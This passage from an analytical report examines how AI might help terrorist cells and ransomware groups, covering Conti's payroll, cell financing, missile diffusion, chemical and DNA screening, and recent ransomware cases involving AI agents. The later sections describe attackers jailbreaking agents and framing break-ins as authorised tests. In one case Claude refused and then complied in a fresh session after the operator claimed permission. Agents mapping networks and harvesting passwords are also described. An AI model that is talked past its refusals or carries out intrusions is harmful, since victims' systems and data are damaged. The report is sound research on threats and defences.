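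Biddle thinks a group's institutions and its stakes in a war explain such behaviour better than its equipment does. Fighting this way takes many specialists who depend on one another, and that cooperation is hard to sustain in a group where power rests on personal loyalty to a leader. Learning to fight this way also takes a lot of effort, and a group fighting over a limited share of some revenue may decide it isn't worth it.

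Hezbollah's success alone can't show how much a group's internal politics matter, because Hezbollah also had good missiles and a state patron, and Israel's army had been preparing for a different kind of war. Biddle accepts that a group facing overwhelming force has to hide, whatever its institutions are like. But as good weapons spread to more groups, he expects internal politics to explain more of the difference between them. Open-weight models should have a similar effect, since every group can download the same one.

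AI could partly weaken his argument, because a group has fewer people to coordinate if a single agent does the work of several specialists. That would help with planning, translation and supply records, but soldiers in neighbouring villages would still have to trust each other to hold their positions.

### A criminal firm's payroll

Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, was an organisation of this kind run for profit. On 25 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, it announced its full support for the Russian government. Two days later someone, reportedly a Ukrainian security researcher, began publishing its internal messages. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 168,000 of them, including one in which a manager listed the monthly salaries in his part of the business.

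| Team | People | Monthly salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering (analysing other software) | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

That is about $1,800 each. The staff worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts, so that someone was always available to fix technical problems or answer victims. Krebs on Security (2022) found in the messages that many complained of exhaustion and monotony, and that Conti had to recruit constantly to replace those who left. Conti also dismissed many employees at once several times after breaches of its own security, which made the group safer but worsened its shortage of staff.

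Recruiters for the ransomware group Conti searched a pirated database of CVs from a legitimate Russian job site and removed the names before showing the CVs to managers, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022). Some recruits did not know they were working for criminals. One programmer, who had probably built a central part of the malware Trickbot, asked what his software did, and his manager told him it analysed advertising. Conti's leader, known as Stern, said that programmers who discovered the truth got a pay rise, and implied that most of them stayed.

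Conti had the kind of discipline problem Shapiro describes. Managers fined programmers for poor work and used the money to fund an employee-of-the-month award worth half a month's salary. Members also argued about targets. When one member wanted to extort a sports clinic, one of the main developers told him that healthcare was off limits. The member replied that the clinic had no resuscitation unit and was insured. The rule was apparently not strict, since the group also attacked Ireland's health service.

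Wages were Conti's largest expense, but it could afford them. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in income, a figure they considered incomplete, and $31.2 million in spending, of which $21.9 million went to wallets used for salaries. Disorganisation was a more obvious problem. Staff repeatedly had to beg for money to pay for servers and internet addresses, and Conti sometimes lost control of infected computers because of a simple oversight.

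Conti's people also endangered the group because of what they knew. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate, a criminal who used Conti's ransomware for a share of the ransoms, published its training materials. The group survived, and after a security firm exposed some of its infrastructure that November, it openly advertised for more criminals. The 2022 leak was far larger, and in 2023 the American and British governments sanctioned seven people whose aliases appear in the leaked messages.

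### The members an AI agent could replace

Most of Conti's staff worked at computers, so a similar group could hand many of their jobs to AI agents. In July 2021, Conti had 62 employees by one manager's count, mostly low-level programmers and testers. Agents would suit this repetitive work well, though someone would still have to check their output. GLM-5.2's score on CAISI's private programming test suggests that the model can help a programmer but not replace one.

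An agent could also translate, draft plans and negotiate with victims at any hour. One Conti manager complained that the group sometimes left victims without an answer for half a day, which made its affiliates nervous. However, negotiating also involves deciding how much money to accept, and a leader might want to approve that himself.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) predicts that even if mature AI agents transformed cybercrime, criminals would still need some human labour, because improvised tools are unreliable and because police, technology companies and rival criminals keep forcing them to adapt. It also predicts that administrative and maintenance work would require less skill. If so, AI would first replace workers in these roles, the kind of employee Conti found hardest to keep.

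Agents would also ease the problem that Shapiro and Siegel modelled. An agent has no use for stolen money, and a leader can run as many copies as his computing power allows, so he wouldn't have to keep a thief for lack of a replacement. An agent could also check human members' expenses and summarise them for the leader, though the members would still have to report what they had spent.

The gain in security could be larger than the gain in labour. In the earlier illustration, if AI doubled each member's output, 12 people could expect to get slightly more done than 50 without it, and their chance of exposure would be 22 per cent instead of 64 per cent. The effect is so large because a group of 50 loses most of its expected work to exposure. The calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, because each member of a smaller group is likely to know more about the rest of it.

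### Records and errors

An AI agent won't defect, but it can leave a lot of evidence. It works from written instructions, and on a long task it needs notes of what it has already done. If the group uses a company's hosted model, the company may be able to read all of this. If the group runs the model itself, police who seize the computer may find in one place information that would otherwise have been split among 20 members. The Conti messages give some idea of how much such records could reveal.

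The group could make itself safer by deleting the notes regularly. But the agent would then lose track of unfinished work and might repeat old mistakes, because the software may retain nothing else between sessions. The leader Shapiro and Siegel describe faces the same tradeoff. His people come and go, so deleting records would make his group safer but less competent.

Agents also make mistakes, and copies of the same model are likely to make similar ones. An agent with access to Conti's money could have paid the bills that Conti's managers forgot, but it could also have paid the wrong person. Outsiders might cause errors deliberately. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model treats as an instruction. A victim negotiating with a criminal's agent would have good reason to try it.

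### Couriers, fighters and guarantors

An AI agent cannot carry a package, guard a road or fight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that it could hire people for the tasks it can't do itself, and a leader could tell each of them only what they need to know. An employee can do important work without understanding its purpose, as the Trickbot programmer did. Hiding the purpose is less likely to succeed with physical work, because a courier can see where he is going and may guess why.

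Hiring strangers also brings back the problem of delegation. A courier can keep the money and never deliver, or call the police. The agent would have to rely on messages and photographs to learn what happened, and these would be further evidence.

CTC Sentinel (2026) reports concern among researchers that chatbots could talk to potential recruits, or even guide attacks, without a human taking part. This would save recruiters a lot of time and might bring in people who would never have met a member, but it would help less with deciding whom to trust. Conti could hire a programmer it had never met because he might work on only one piece of software. A bomb-making cell would take a much greater risk with a recruit who had spoken only to a chatbot, and the recruit could not be sure that the chatbot didn't belong to the police.

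Secret groups often rely on a guarantor, someone both sides know, to vouch for a newcomer. People believe the guarantor partly because he will suffer if he is wrong. An AI model has no reputation or family at stake, and the police can run a copy of it as easily as the group can.

The same applies to trust between groups. Kempkey and colleagues think AI might shorten the decades that a patron needs to build a network of allied forces, but they are less confident about this than about AI's help with planning attacks, because it has no precedent. AI could help two groups translate messages and arrange deliveries, but it's harder to see how it would have replaced the meetings between al-Qaeda and Hezbollah, since each side had to decide whether to let the other's people see its operations.

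Ransomware groups could therefore replace far more of their members with AI than insurgents could. An insurgent group that used AI for bookkeeping, translation and programming would still need nearly all its fighters, who are the members most likely to use more violence than their leaders want. For lone attackers, an AI agent could provide some of the help that would otherwise come from accomplices.

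## Money, materials and supply

Even a skilled group whose members trust one another needs money. How much it needs depends mostly on whether it wants to carry out one attack or keep an organisation going for years.

### The price of an attack

*The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) used court documents and press reports to study the 40 best-documented of 110 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Its cost estimates cover travel, training, weapons, vehicles and rented workshops, but not food or housing.

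| Estimated cost | Plots |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the plot ended before any spending | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Some would have cost more if the police had not intervened, since Oftedal counted only what a cell had spent by then. Even the Madrid train bombings of 2004, one of the three most expensive cases, cost little compared with the damage they did.

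Most terrorist cells paid for their plots with ordinary income. Almost half were entirely self-financed, and salaries and savings were the most common source of money. In June 2007 a junior hospital doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in London, then drove a third car into the terminal at Glasgow airport. Their group had an income of about £12,000 in the three months before the attacks, mainly from the doctor's salary and savings. None of the cars exploded, and only the engineer died. The group lacked skill, and more money would not obviously have fixed that.

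Even a cheap plot can cost more than its planners can afford. In almost a third of the cases, Oftedal found signs that the cell or its members were short of money. One man whom al-Qaeda had chosen to blow up an airliner said he agreed to take the bomb to Britain only because al-Qaeda paid for his ticket home. He may have been making excuses, but others in the sample could not afford to travel to training camps.

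About 10 of the 19 self-financed cells launched their attacks, compared with 4 of the 19 that had outside support. With so few cases the difference could be due to chance, but there is a plausible reason for it. Money from abroad connects a cell to people the police may already be watching, and the plots it pays for tend to be larger and more complicated. Outside support also became rarer. All five cells from before 2001 had some, and none of the six after 2010 is known to have received any from other terrorists. Oftedal thinks tighter financial controls after the September 11 attacks are a likely cause. If so, the controls reduced outside support but also pushed cells towards sources of money that are harder to notice.

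Groups that govern territory need far more. The Islamic State required hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the Middle East, according to *The Globalisation of Terrorism* (2016). It took an estimated $400 million in cash when it captured Mosul, and the American government estimated in 2015 that it was earning $500 million a year from oil. At $10,000 each, a year's oil income would have paid for 50,000 plots like those in Europe. But groups that govern must also pay salaries and fund public services, and some run training camps that small cells abroad can use for free.

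*Funding in Place* (Bauer and Levitt, 2022) describes how groups in badly governed areas live off the local population and resources. This income depends on holding the area, which still takes fighters.

### Why dynamite and rifles spread

A group with money still needs someone to sell it weapons. The terrorism historian Audrey Kurth Cronin argues in *Power to the People* (2019) that the technologies that most help small groups are accessible, cheap, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. They are also no longer cutting-edge, as a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* notes. Her main examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle.

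Dynamite was an industrial product, and mines and builders wanted a lot of it. The University of Michigan STPP, a programme on technology policy, points out that nobody strictly enforced any terms of use, so striking miners and political assassins could use it too. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings, and the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives, according to War on the Rocks. (Small Wars Journal gives the distance as 200 miles for most attacks in Europe.)

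This suggests that attackers used whatever was on sale nearby, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A circle with a 150-mile radius is larger than England, and much of industrial Europe must have been that close to a factory. The factories also stood near the mines and cities where angry workers lived, so attacks might have been common there even if dynamite had been equally easy to buy everywhere.

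The Kalashnikov fits Cronin's criteria even better, because it is very hard to break. Small Wars Journal reports that the rifle and its descendants kill an estimated quarter of a million people a year. The rifle needs hardly any maintenance and its users need little training, so an organisation can adopt it with very little effort.

An open-weight model meets several of these criteria too, but unlike dynamite or a rifle, it is not itself a physical weapon. A group that downloads a model still has to obtain the explosive or the weapon, unless its target is a computer.

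### Why few groups have shot at airliners

Portable anti-aircraft missiles are another weapon that might be expected to spread and do great harm. Each fits in the back of a car, and one person can fire it from the shoulder. About 20 countries have produced roughly a million of them in total. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 RAND study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues, lists 57 armed groups that have or may have such missiles.

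Yet the study found only 65 attacks on civilian airliners from 1973 to 2018, which together killed more than 1,000 people. There were 8 in the 1970s, 21 in the 1980s, 29 in the 1990s and 7 in the 2000s, the last in 2007. *Arsenal Upgrades* (Schroeder, 2026) finds that there has now been no successful attack for 18 years.

Better control of government stockpiles may be one reason attacks on airliners have fallen steeply since the early 2000s. In that time the United States and its partners have helped destroy tens of thousands of surplus missiles and guard thousands more. But wars were also ending. Angola accounts for 22 of the 65 attacks, all apparently by one rebel group, and they stopped when the country's civil war ended in 2002.

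The missiles have also been spreading again since 2011, but the attacks have not returned. Schroeder reports that armed groups had advanced models in nine states and territories of the Middle East and North Africa by 2024. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army, have acquired at least eight models, including one that nobody had previously documented outside government hands. IFALPA's *MANPADS* (2026), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, puts the number of missiles held by non-state actors at several thousand.

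Stockpile control better explains which groups lack missiles. Most of the groups that have them either get military aid from a state or have captured a government depot. Schroeder finds that few groups outside the Middle East and North Africa obtain them, even among rich ones such as drug cartels. The cartels buy drones in shops and can afford expensive jammers, so price probably does not stop them from getting missiles.

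Old parts and poor training cause some failures. Syrian rebels said that dozens of their missiles malfunctioned or did not work at all. Rebels in Darfur received missiles but no training from a southern Sudanese force, and UN investigators judged the missiles to be of limited use to them. But some batteries have reportedly still worked after more than 25 years, newer models are easier to use, and IFALPA warns that recent wars have produced more trained users.

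Attacks seem to be rare mostly because few are attempted. Faulty parts or bad training should have left a record of failed attempts, but Zeigler and colleagues found no attempts from 2008 to 2018, though some misfires may have gone unnoticed. When attackers did fire, they often succeeded, bringing down the plane in 34 of the 41 attacks on propeller planes and 7 of the 17 on jets.

Choice of target probably explains much of the low attempt rate. Of the 65 attacks, 59 took place in countries at war. A group fighting a government with an air force has an obvious military use for missiles, and the RSF has fired them at the Sudanese army's aircraft. A group that wants to attack an airliner in a peaceful country has to obtain a missile and then get it there. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are harder to explain, since both are thought to have had missiles and neither avoids killing civilians. The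 al-Qaeda branch that French forces fought in Mali in 2013 and 2014 had even written its own instructions for using the missiles, yet no attack on an airliner followed.

AI would therefore do little to bring such attacks back. It could help with training, but most groups do not seem to lack training.

### Licences and screened orders

Controls on ingredients are meant to stop an attacker earlier. Since 2021, European Union rules have barred private buyers from getting several ingredients for explosives above certain concentrations without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious orders. Some countries issue no licences. In the United States, the main federal programme for protecting dangerous chemicals at industrial sites expired in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. Farms and factories need many of the same substances, so even strict rules leave large amounts in circulation.

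DNA is easier to check, because most laboratories order it from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. In most countries they do this voluntarily. American rules from 2024 applied to buyers with federal research funding, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for replacing them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory. In 2026 the strength of screening still varied between countries and suppliers.

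AI can weaken screening directly. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins. Updated software caught most of them. Anyone trying to exploit the remaining gap would still have to make the protein and test whether it worked, which takes laboratory skill that beginners lack.

An AI model cannot make a company ship an order. Licences and screening also deter some buyers from trying. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had plenty of money but was afraid to order bacteria from a legitimate collection. Counts of refused orders leave out the orders people were too afraid to place, so they probably understate how much these controls achieve.

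### Getting victims to pay

A criminal who has broken into a company still has to persuade it to pay, and this has become harder. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. The company had found about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more. Its first count for 2024 was $813 million, so gangs' income hardly changed even though they claimed 50 per cent more attacks.

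About 28 per cent of ransomware victims paid in 2025. The rate had been 79 per cent in 2022 and a little over 60 per cent in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If these figures are right, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, and the average payment was about 50 per cent higher. But some of the fall in the payment rate may not be real, because gangs can claim attacks that did little damage or never happened.

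Other sources give very different rates, mainly because they cover different victims. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) is by Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports on 29 negotiations by another such company. Sophos (2026), a security firm, asked organisations what had happened to them.

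| Reported by | Victims covered | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| The Record | Ransomware victims, 2025 | 28% |
| Coveware | Clients who had data stolen but not locked, second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Hinton | GuidePoint's negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Sophos | Organisations whose data attackers had locked, 2026 report | 48% |

Victims whose data is locked have a practical reason to pay, because they may get it back. If the data was only stolen, the victim is paying for a promise to delete it and cannot check whether the thief has done so. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 hackers stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid them to delete the data, but a second criminal group also had samples.

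Data theft alone used to pay much better. In 2021 the gang CL0P bought a way into a widely used file-transfer product, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars, and stole data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of those organisations paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

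AI can't prove that a criminal has deleted every copy of stolen data, though it can write a more persuasive threat and might help him choose victims with more to lose. A few very large payments, mostly from law firms worried about their clients' secrets, pushed the average payment in Coveware's cases to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median fell to $150,000. The group behind these payments relied on phone calls and sometimes sent people into offices posing as IT staff. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecasts that similar campaigns will affect most of America's 100 largest law firms.

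Falling payment rates have not reduced the number of attacks. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, and GuidePoint's separate count of 2,760 was also a record. One reason may be that attacks are getting cheaper. The Record reports that the average price hackers charge each other for access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The price fell partly because much of the access on sale is of limited use.

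Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs a gang $10,000 in labour and access, and each victim who pays hands over $60,000. The gang breaks even if one victim in six pays. If AI reduces the cost of an attack to $2,000, the gang breaks even if one in 30 pays. Cheaper attacks could therefore cancel out much of what victims achieve by refusing to pay.

Refusing to pay a ransom also doesn't prevent the other damage an attack causes. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransoms Chainalysis had traced worldwide that year. Attackers who only want to disrupt a company don't need a ransom to succeed.

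### Turning cryptocurrency into money

Gangs usually take payment in cryptocurrency, which investigators can trace and sometimes seize. After the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoins in 2021, the Justice Department recovered about 64 of them within weeks. More recently, American and European authorities have sanctioned or charged the people behind several laundering services and companies that rent servers to criminals.

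These operations make laundering riskier, but plenty of capacity remains. *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. All the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year equalled about 5 per cent of the amount those networks handled. A ransomware gang is therefore more likely to lack paying victims than a launderer, though it may pay a high fee or lose some of the money in the process.

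Thieves who take cryptocurrency directly don't need the victim's consent. They stole more than $3.4 billion in 2025, and North Korea took about 59 per cent of it (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). That is more than twice what all ransomware gangs are known to have earned. But few lagging actors are as good as North Korea at laundering what they steal, and few work, as its hackers do, for a government that doesn't intend to arrest them.

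### What AI makes cheaper

AI could make fraud a more common source of money for small cells. Oftedal found no large online frauds among her 40 cases. One of them, a cell in Birmingham, collected more than £13,000 in the name of a charity, kept most of it, and lost £9,000 trading currencies. Since voice-cloning scams can run on a single desktop computer, a cell may now be able to raise $10,000 without members on good salaries or a sponsor abroad. Fraud creates victims who may go to the police, but in Oftedal's sample, cells funded partly by crime were no more likely to be caught.

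This would help the third of cells that were short of money, though many of them also lacked skill. It would matter much less to a group that governs territory. To match the Islamic State's oil income, such a group would have to steal about a quarter of what North Korea steals in a year.

Design is getting cheaper too. A model can help an engineer adapt a drone to the available parts, which makes it harder to stop a group by restricting one component.

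AI can also speed up the search for suppliers. The Islamic State's drone buyers had to approach companies one at a time, while an AI agent could search hundreds of catalogues and write to every supplier in an afternoon. This saves time and adds little risk when the buyer wants ordinary parts, but it is riskier for a controlled chemical or a missile, because each inquiry reaches another person who may report it.

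## Ransomware groups with AI agents

Ransomware groups avoid most of the obstacles that slow down bomb-makers and drone teams. They don't need to buy controlled materials or set up a laboratory. A failed break-in usually sets them back little, and they can buy most of what they can't do themselves from other criminals. If AI removes the limits on lagging actors in any area, it should do so first in ransomware.

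BabidiGhost, an operation apparently run by one French-speaking man with an AI agent whose safeguards he had bypassed, shows how cheap it has become to attempt an attack. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that the agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a data-analysis program, in four weeks. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers*, the man targeted 19,979 servers, and his recorded bill for the AI model was about $27. About 95 per cent of the attempts failed, but the AI bill averaged less than three cents per success. SOCRadar found no sign that he used flaws unknown to the software's makers. He wasn't running ransomware, but a ransomware group could start from the same kind of access.

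### The parts of an attack

In a ransomware attack, criminals get into a victim's network, spread to the computers that matter, steal data or encrypt it (make it unreadable without a key), and negotiate a payment. Different criminals often handle different steps. Access brokers break into networks and sell the access. CloudSEK, a security firm, examined the server of one broker who had broken into schools, healthcare providers and government bodies in more than a dozen countries. In several cases, ransomware groups claimed the same victims within weeks. A few brokers dominate this trade. One estimate, from expert discussions that Murray and colleagues held for their study of cyber risk, was that eight brokers post 80 per cent of all offers.

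An affiliate can use this access to attack with ransomware from another group, which often also negotiates with the victim and launders the money. Murray and colleagues assume the supplier takes about 20 per cent of the ransom, but the terms vary. CloudSEK (2026) traced payments to a gang called Aurora, or Aur0ra, and found that the smaller share ranged from 21 to 46 per cent. CloudSEK's sources said affiliates negotiate their cut for each victim.

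The ransomware market lets criminals pay others to do the steps they are bad at, so an AI agent can be useful without being able to carry out a whole attack. An affiliate who buys access and uses someone else's ransomware mainly needs help spreading through the network and finding valuable data. Investigators found most of the agents in 2026 at these two stages.

### The Rhysida affiliate

Rhysida has named close to 300 victims since 2023, including the British Library, according to CybelAngel's *Rhysida Ransomware Explained*. At the end of November 2026, CloudSEK described what it found on a server that a Rhysida affiliate had left open to the internet. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises the findings.

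The affiliate used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to scout targets, work on tools and keep the operation going from one session to the next. The affiliate kept handover notes in Russian to paste into each new session. The notes listed the target, the access the agent already had and the rules it had to follow, including one against testing stolen passwords without permission. The affiliate chose the targets and approved sensitive actions.

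Most of what the affiliate tried failed. A search of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one software flaw led to no confirmed break-ins. The affiliate never found a target for a program meant to attack another flaw, and several rounds of guessing passwords at different organisations produced no working logins.

ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* reports that every confirmed entry came from a leaked password, a default password or unpatched software. Some companies' remote-access systems accepted leaked passwords because the companies did not require a second login check. A forestry company had never changed the default password on an internal management system. The most damaging break-ins used a flaw in Metabase that victims had not patched, and which BabidiGhost also exploited. The affiliate's notes listed more than a hundred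 database connections, and the stolen data included tax and bank records from an Asian logistics company.

IntelFusions concludes that the agent made it easier to keep trying all these routes at once. That is plausible, but automated scanning for known flaws is much older than AI agents, and we can't tell from the server how many of the attempts the affiliate would have made without AI.

In October the affiliate tried to log in to a Brazilian state court with an employee's password, but a second login check stopped the attempt. Rhysida named the court as a victim in November, and the court confirmed a leak of files. CloudSEK has high confidence that this affiliate was the most likely route to the breach. If so, blocking the October attempt did not prevent the breach.

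Like other secret groups' records, the affiliate's notes also helped investigators, who could reconstruct the operation and warn victims. CloudSEK used the Russian handover notes as part of its evidence that the affiliate spoke Russian, whereas another firm, Hunt.io, had attributed some of the same infrastructure to Chinese speakers.

### The attack on British schools

In September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into the network of a group of schools in Britain and spread from one school to others. The security firm Bitdefender investigated. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu writes that a person did some of the work and an AI model apparently did the rest, and that this was the firm's first such case.

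Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it inferred the use of AI from how the attacker behaved. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would probably take longer to do a complete rewrite. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task. Baciu thinks a person was probably choosing each task while a model read the error messages and tried again.

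The model also made mistakes. One command to the schools' backup software used settings that did not match the manufacturer's manual, as if the model had written it from memory. But persistence made up for some of this. The attacker had to link the schools' separate systems of user accounts, a task that fails if one detail is wrong. Baciu suggests that models suit such work because each error message helps with the next attempt. Defenders can easily notice new links of this kind, because schools rarely create them.

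The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The timing pattern rests on nine retries, and Bitdefender could not rule out that a person was copying commands between the model and the network. The tools were all familiar, so a skilled person could have carried out the same attack. AI may have saved the affiliate time or made up for a lack of skill, and the commands alone don't show which.

### Aur0ra's agents

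Investigators have better evidence about Aur0ra. In late August Sophos recovered records from Cursor, a commercial coding assistant that the gang had used. The records showed that people gave the agents working logins, a target and an objective, and that the agents then mapped the network, looked for passwords in documents and backups, and moved between computers with little supervision (Markovic, 2026, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*).

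In some organisations' networks, the agents took control of the system that manages every user's account. Three of these organisations later appeared on the website where Aur0ra names its victims. People still broke into the networks and launched the ransomware themselves.

The agents needed correction. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less noisy. On a real network, unlike the British institute's simulated one, an affiliate can lose the access he paid for after a single alarm.

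The gang used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, and got around their safeguards by presenting the break-ins as authorised security tests. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes another intrusion in which Anthropic's Claude recognised that the target was a live system and refused to continue. The operator opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied. Refusals like this may delay an attacker by only a few minutes.

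Another firm, Gambit Security, found that an Aur0ra operator used an agent against 10 victims in April and May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the agent did not always achieve its goals. OODA Loop reports that at least seven companies were breached, and compares the agent to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call.

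It is hard to tell how many of Aur0ra's successes AI contributed to. CloudSEK found that one affiliate compromised more than 20 organisations between April and July and gained deep access to 17 of them. It says the affiliate planned attacks with Cursor in the final weeks of that period, while Gambit found agents in use in April and May. The two firms apparently studied the same exposed files, so they may have emphasised different uses. The affiliate also had private tools and a well-practised routine, so it might have got into many of those networks without an agent.

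### The 62 targets

In October SOCRadar reported on affiliates of two other ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, who had targeted an estimated 62 organisations. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes their method as "AI-executed, human-approved". A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, and an agent carried out the steps.

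The affiliates got in through unpatched internet-facing systems, such as remote-access software. Of seven flaws listed in their records, three were in active use, and the other four were at most ready for use. Reused passwords then helped them spread more than anything else did. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security software. The affiliates had mixed results when they tried to disable security products, according to their own logs.

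If a person really reviewed every step, human attention limited how many victims the affiliates could attack at once. They could remove that limit by letting the agent act alone, but then nobody would catch its mistakes. Help Net Security reported that, at an Australian utility, an agent tried to change the settings of a firewall, which filters traffic into a network, and made the firewall unreachable. Such a mistake could hurt the victim without earning the attacker anything, and the utility's staff would easily notice it.

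Some attackers already supervise their agents less. *Compromised GitLab credentials* describes an affiliate who gave an agent the address of a company's code storage and a stolen login, and left it to adapt the attack to that company. The agent ran on DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, and the AI for each attack cost between $0.40 and $4.00. The affiliate stole data without encrypting it and had the AI prepare files to pressure victims. In July, the security firm Sysdig reported the first known ransomware campaign run by an AI agent (Asokan, 2026, *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign*). The attacker got in through an exposed server running software for building AI applications.

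Several of these cases were discovered because someone left a server open to the internet. Careless criminals are therefore overrepresented, and more careful ones may be using agents more effectively. The cases show that established affiliates can use agents in real attacks, but they are weak evidence of how common this is.

### Where the 84 per cent comes from

The security company Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. Among the ransomware victims surveyed, 84 per cent reported that criminals had used AI in attacks on them. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) wrongly presents this share of victims as a share of attacks. The two can differ because one victim may suffer several attacks.

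A larger problem is that victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, or which model. A well-written email may come from a model or from a criminal who writes well. Bitdefender had a detailed record of the commands used against the schools and still couldn't identify the model. An ordinary IT department usually has less evidence.

Other counts ask different questions and get very different answers.

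| Reported by | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Surveyed victims who reported that attackers used AI | 84% |
| Proofpoint | Affected organisations that said AI made the attack more effective | 65% |
| Sophos | Investigated AI-related cases in which attackers used AI as a tool | 3 of 38 |

Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) is another survey by a security company, with 953 respondents in 12 countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026), it describes attackers using AI mostly to write more convincing phishing emails, impersonate people and steal passwords. These uses could help an attacker a great deal, but they are very different from an agent moving through a network.

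Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that the company had tagged as involving AI. Only 34 were malicious and meaningfully connected to AI. In another 25, security software had reacted to harmless AI programming tools, and in 27 the mention of AI was incidental. The researchers added four cases found in other ways, for a total of 38. In 35 of these, criminals exploited people's interest in AI, mostly by disguising malware as Claude or another AI product. Criminals used AI as a tool in only three cases, and no agent ran the attack in any of them.

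Sophos probably missed some cases, because a criminal who asks a model for advice on his own computer leaves no trace of it on the victim's. Its review also ended before the autumn attacks. The surveys probably overcount. If "linked" includes any email that a model helped to write, 84 per cent might even be right, but we could infer little from it about how much harm AI added.

In 2025, MIT took down a working paper that gave a similar figure. The paper, from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80 per cent of the previous year's ransomware attacks to criminals who used AI. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, had objected that it had no good evidence for this. Its definition was also very broad, since a group that uses AI does not necessarily use it in every attack.

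### Victims and losses

If AI had greatly improved most attacks, the number of victims or the size of their losses should have grown. The number of victims has grown, with gangs claiming 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 and a record number in the third quarter of 2026. Attempts that take less time or money would have this effect.

The growth may have causes other than AI. The security firm S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper (2026), and small gangs claimed most of the victims in the record quarter, according to IntelFusions. AI could help small gangs get started. But a count cited by Murray and colleagues had already risen from 68 active groups in 2023 to 95 in 2024, when AI agents were still poor at hacking. Affiliates of LockBit, the largest group, also had to join or start other groups after the police takedown in 2024.

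Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack, excluding any ransom, rose 11 per cent to $1.7 million. But SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026*, which covers the same survey, reports that the median ransom demand fell from $1.32 million to $698,000 and the median payment from $1 million to $769,000. The share of victims who restored their data from backups rose from 54 to 66 per cent.

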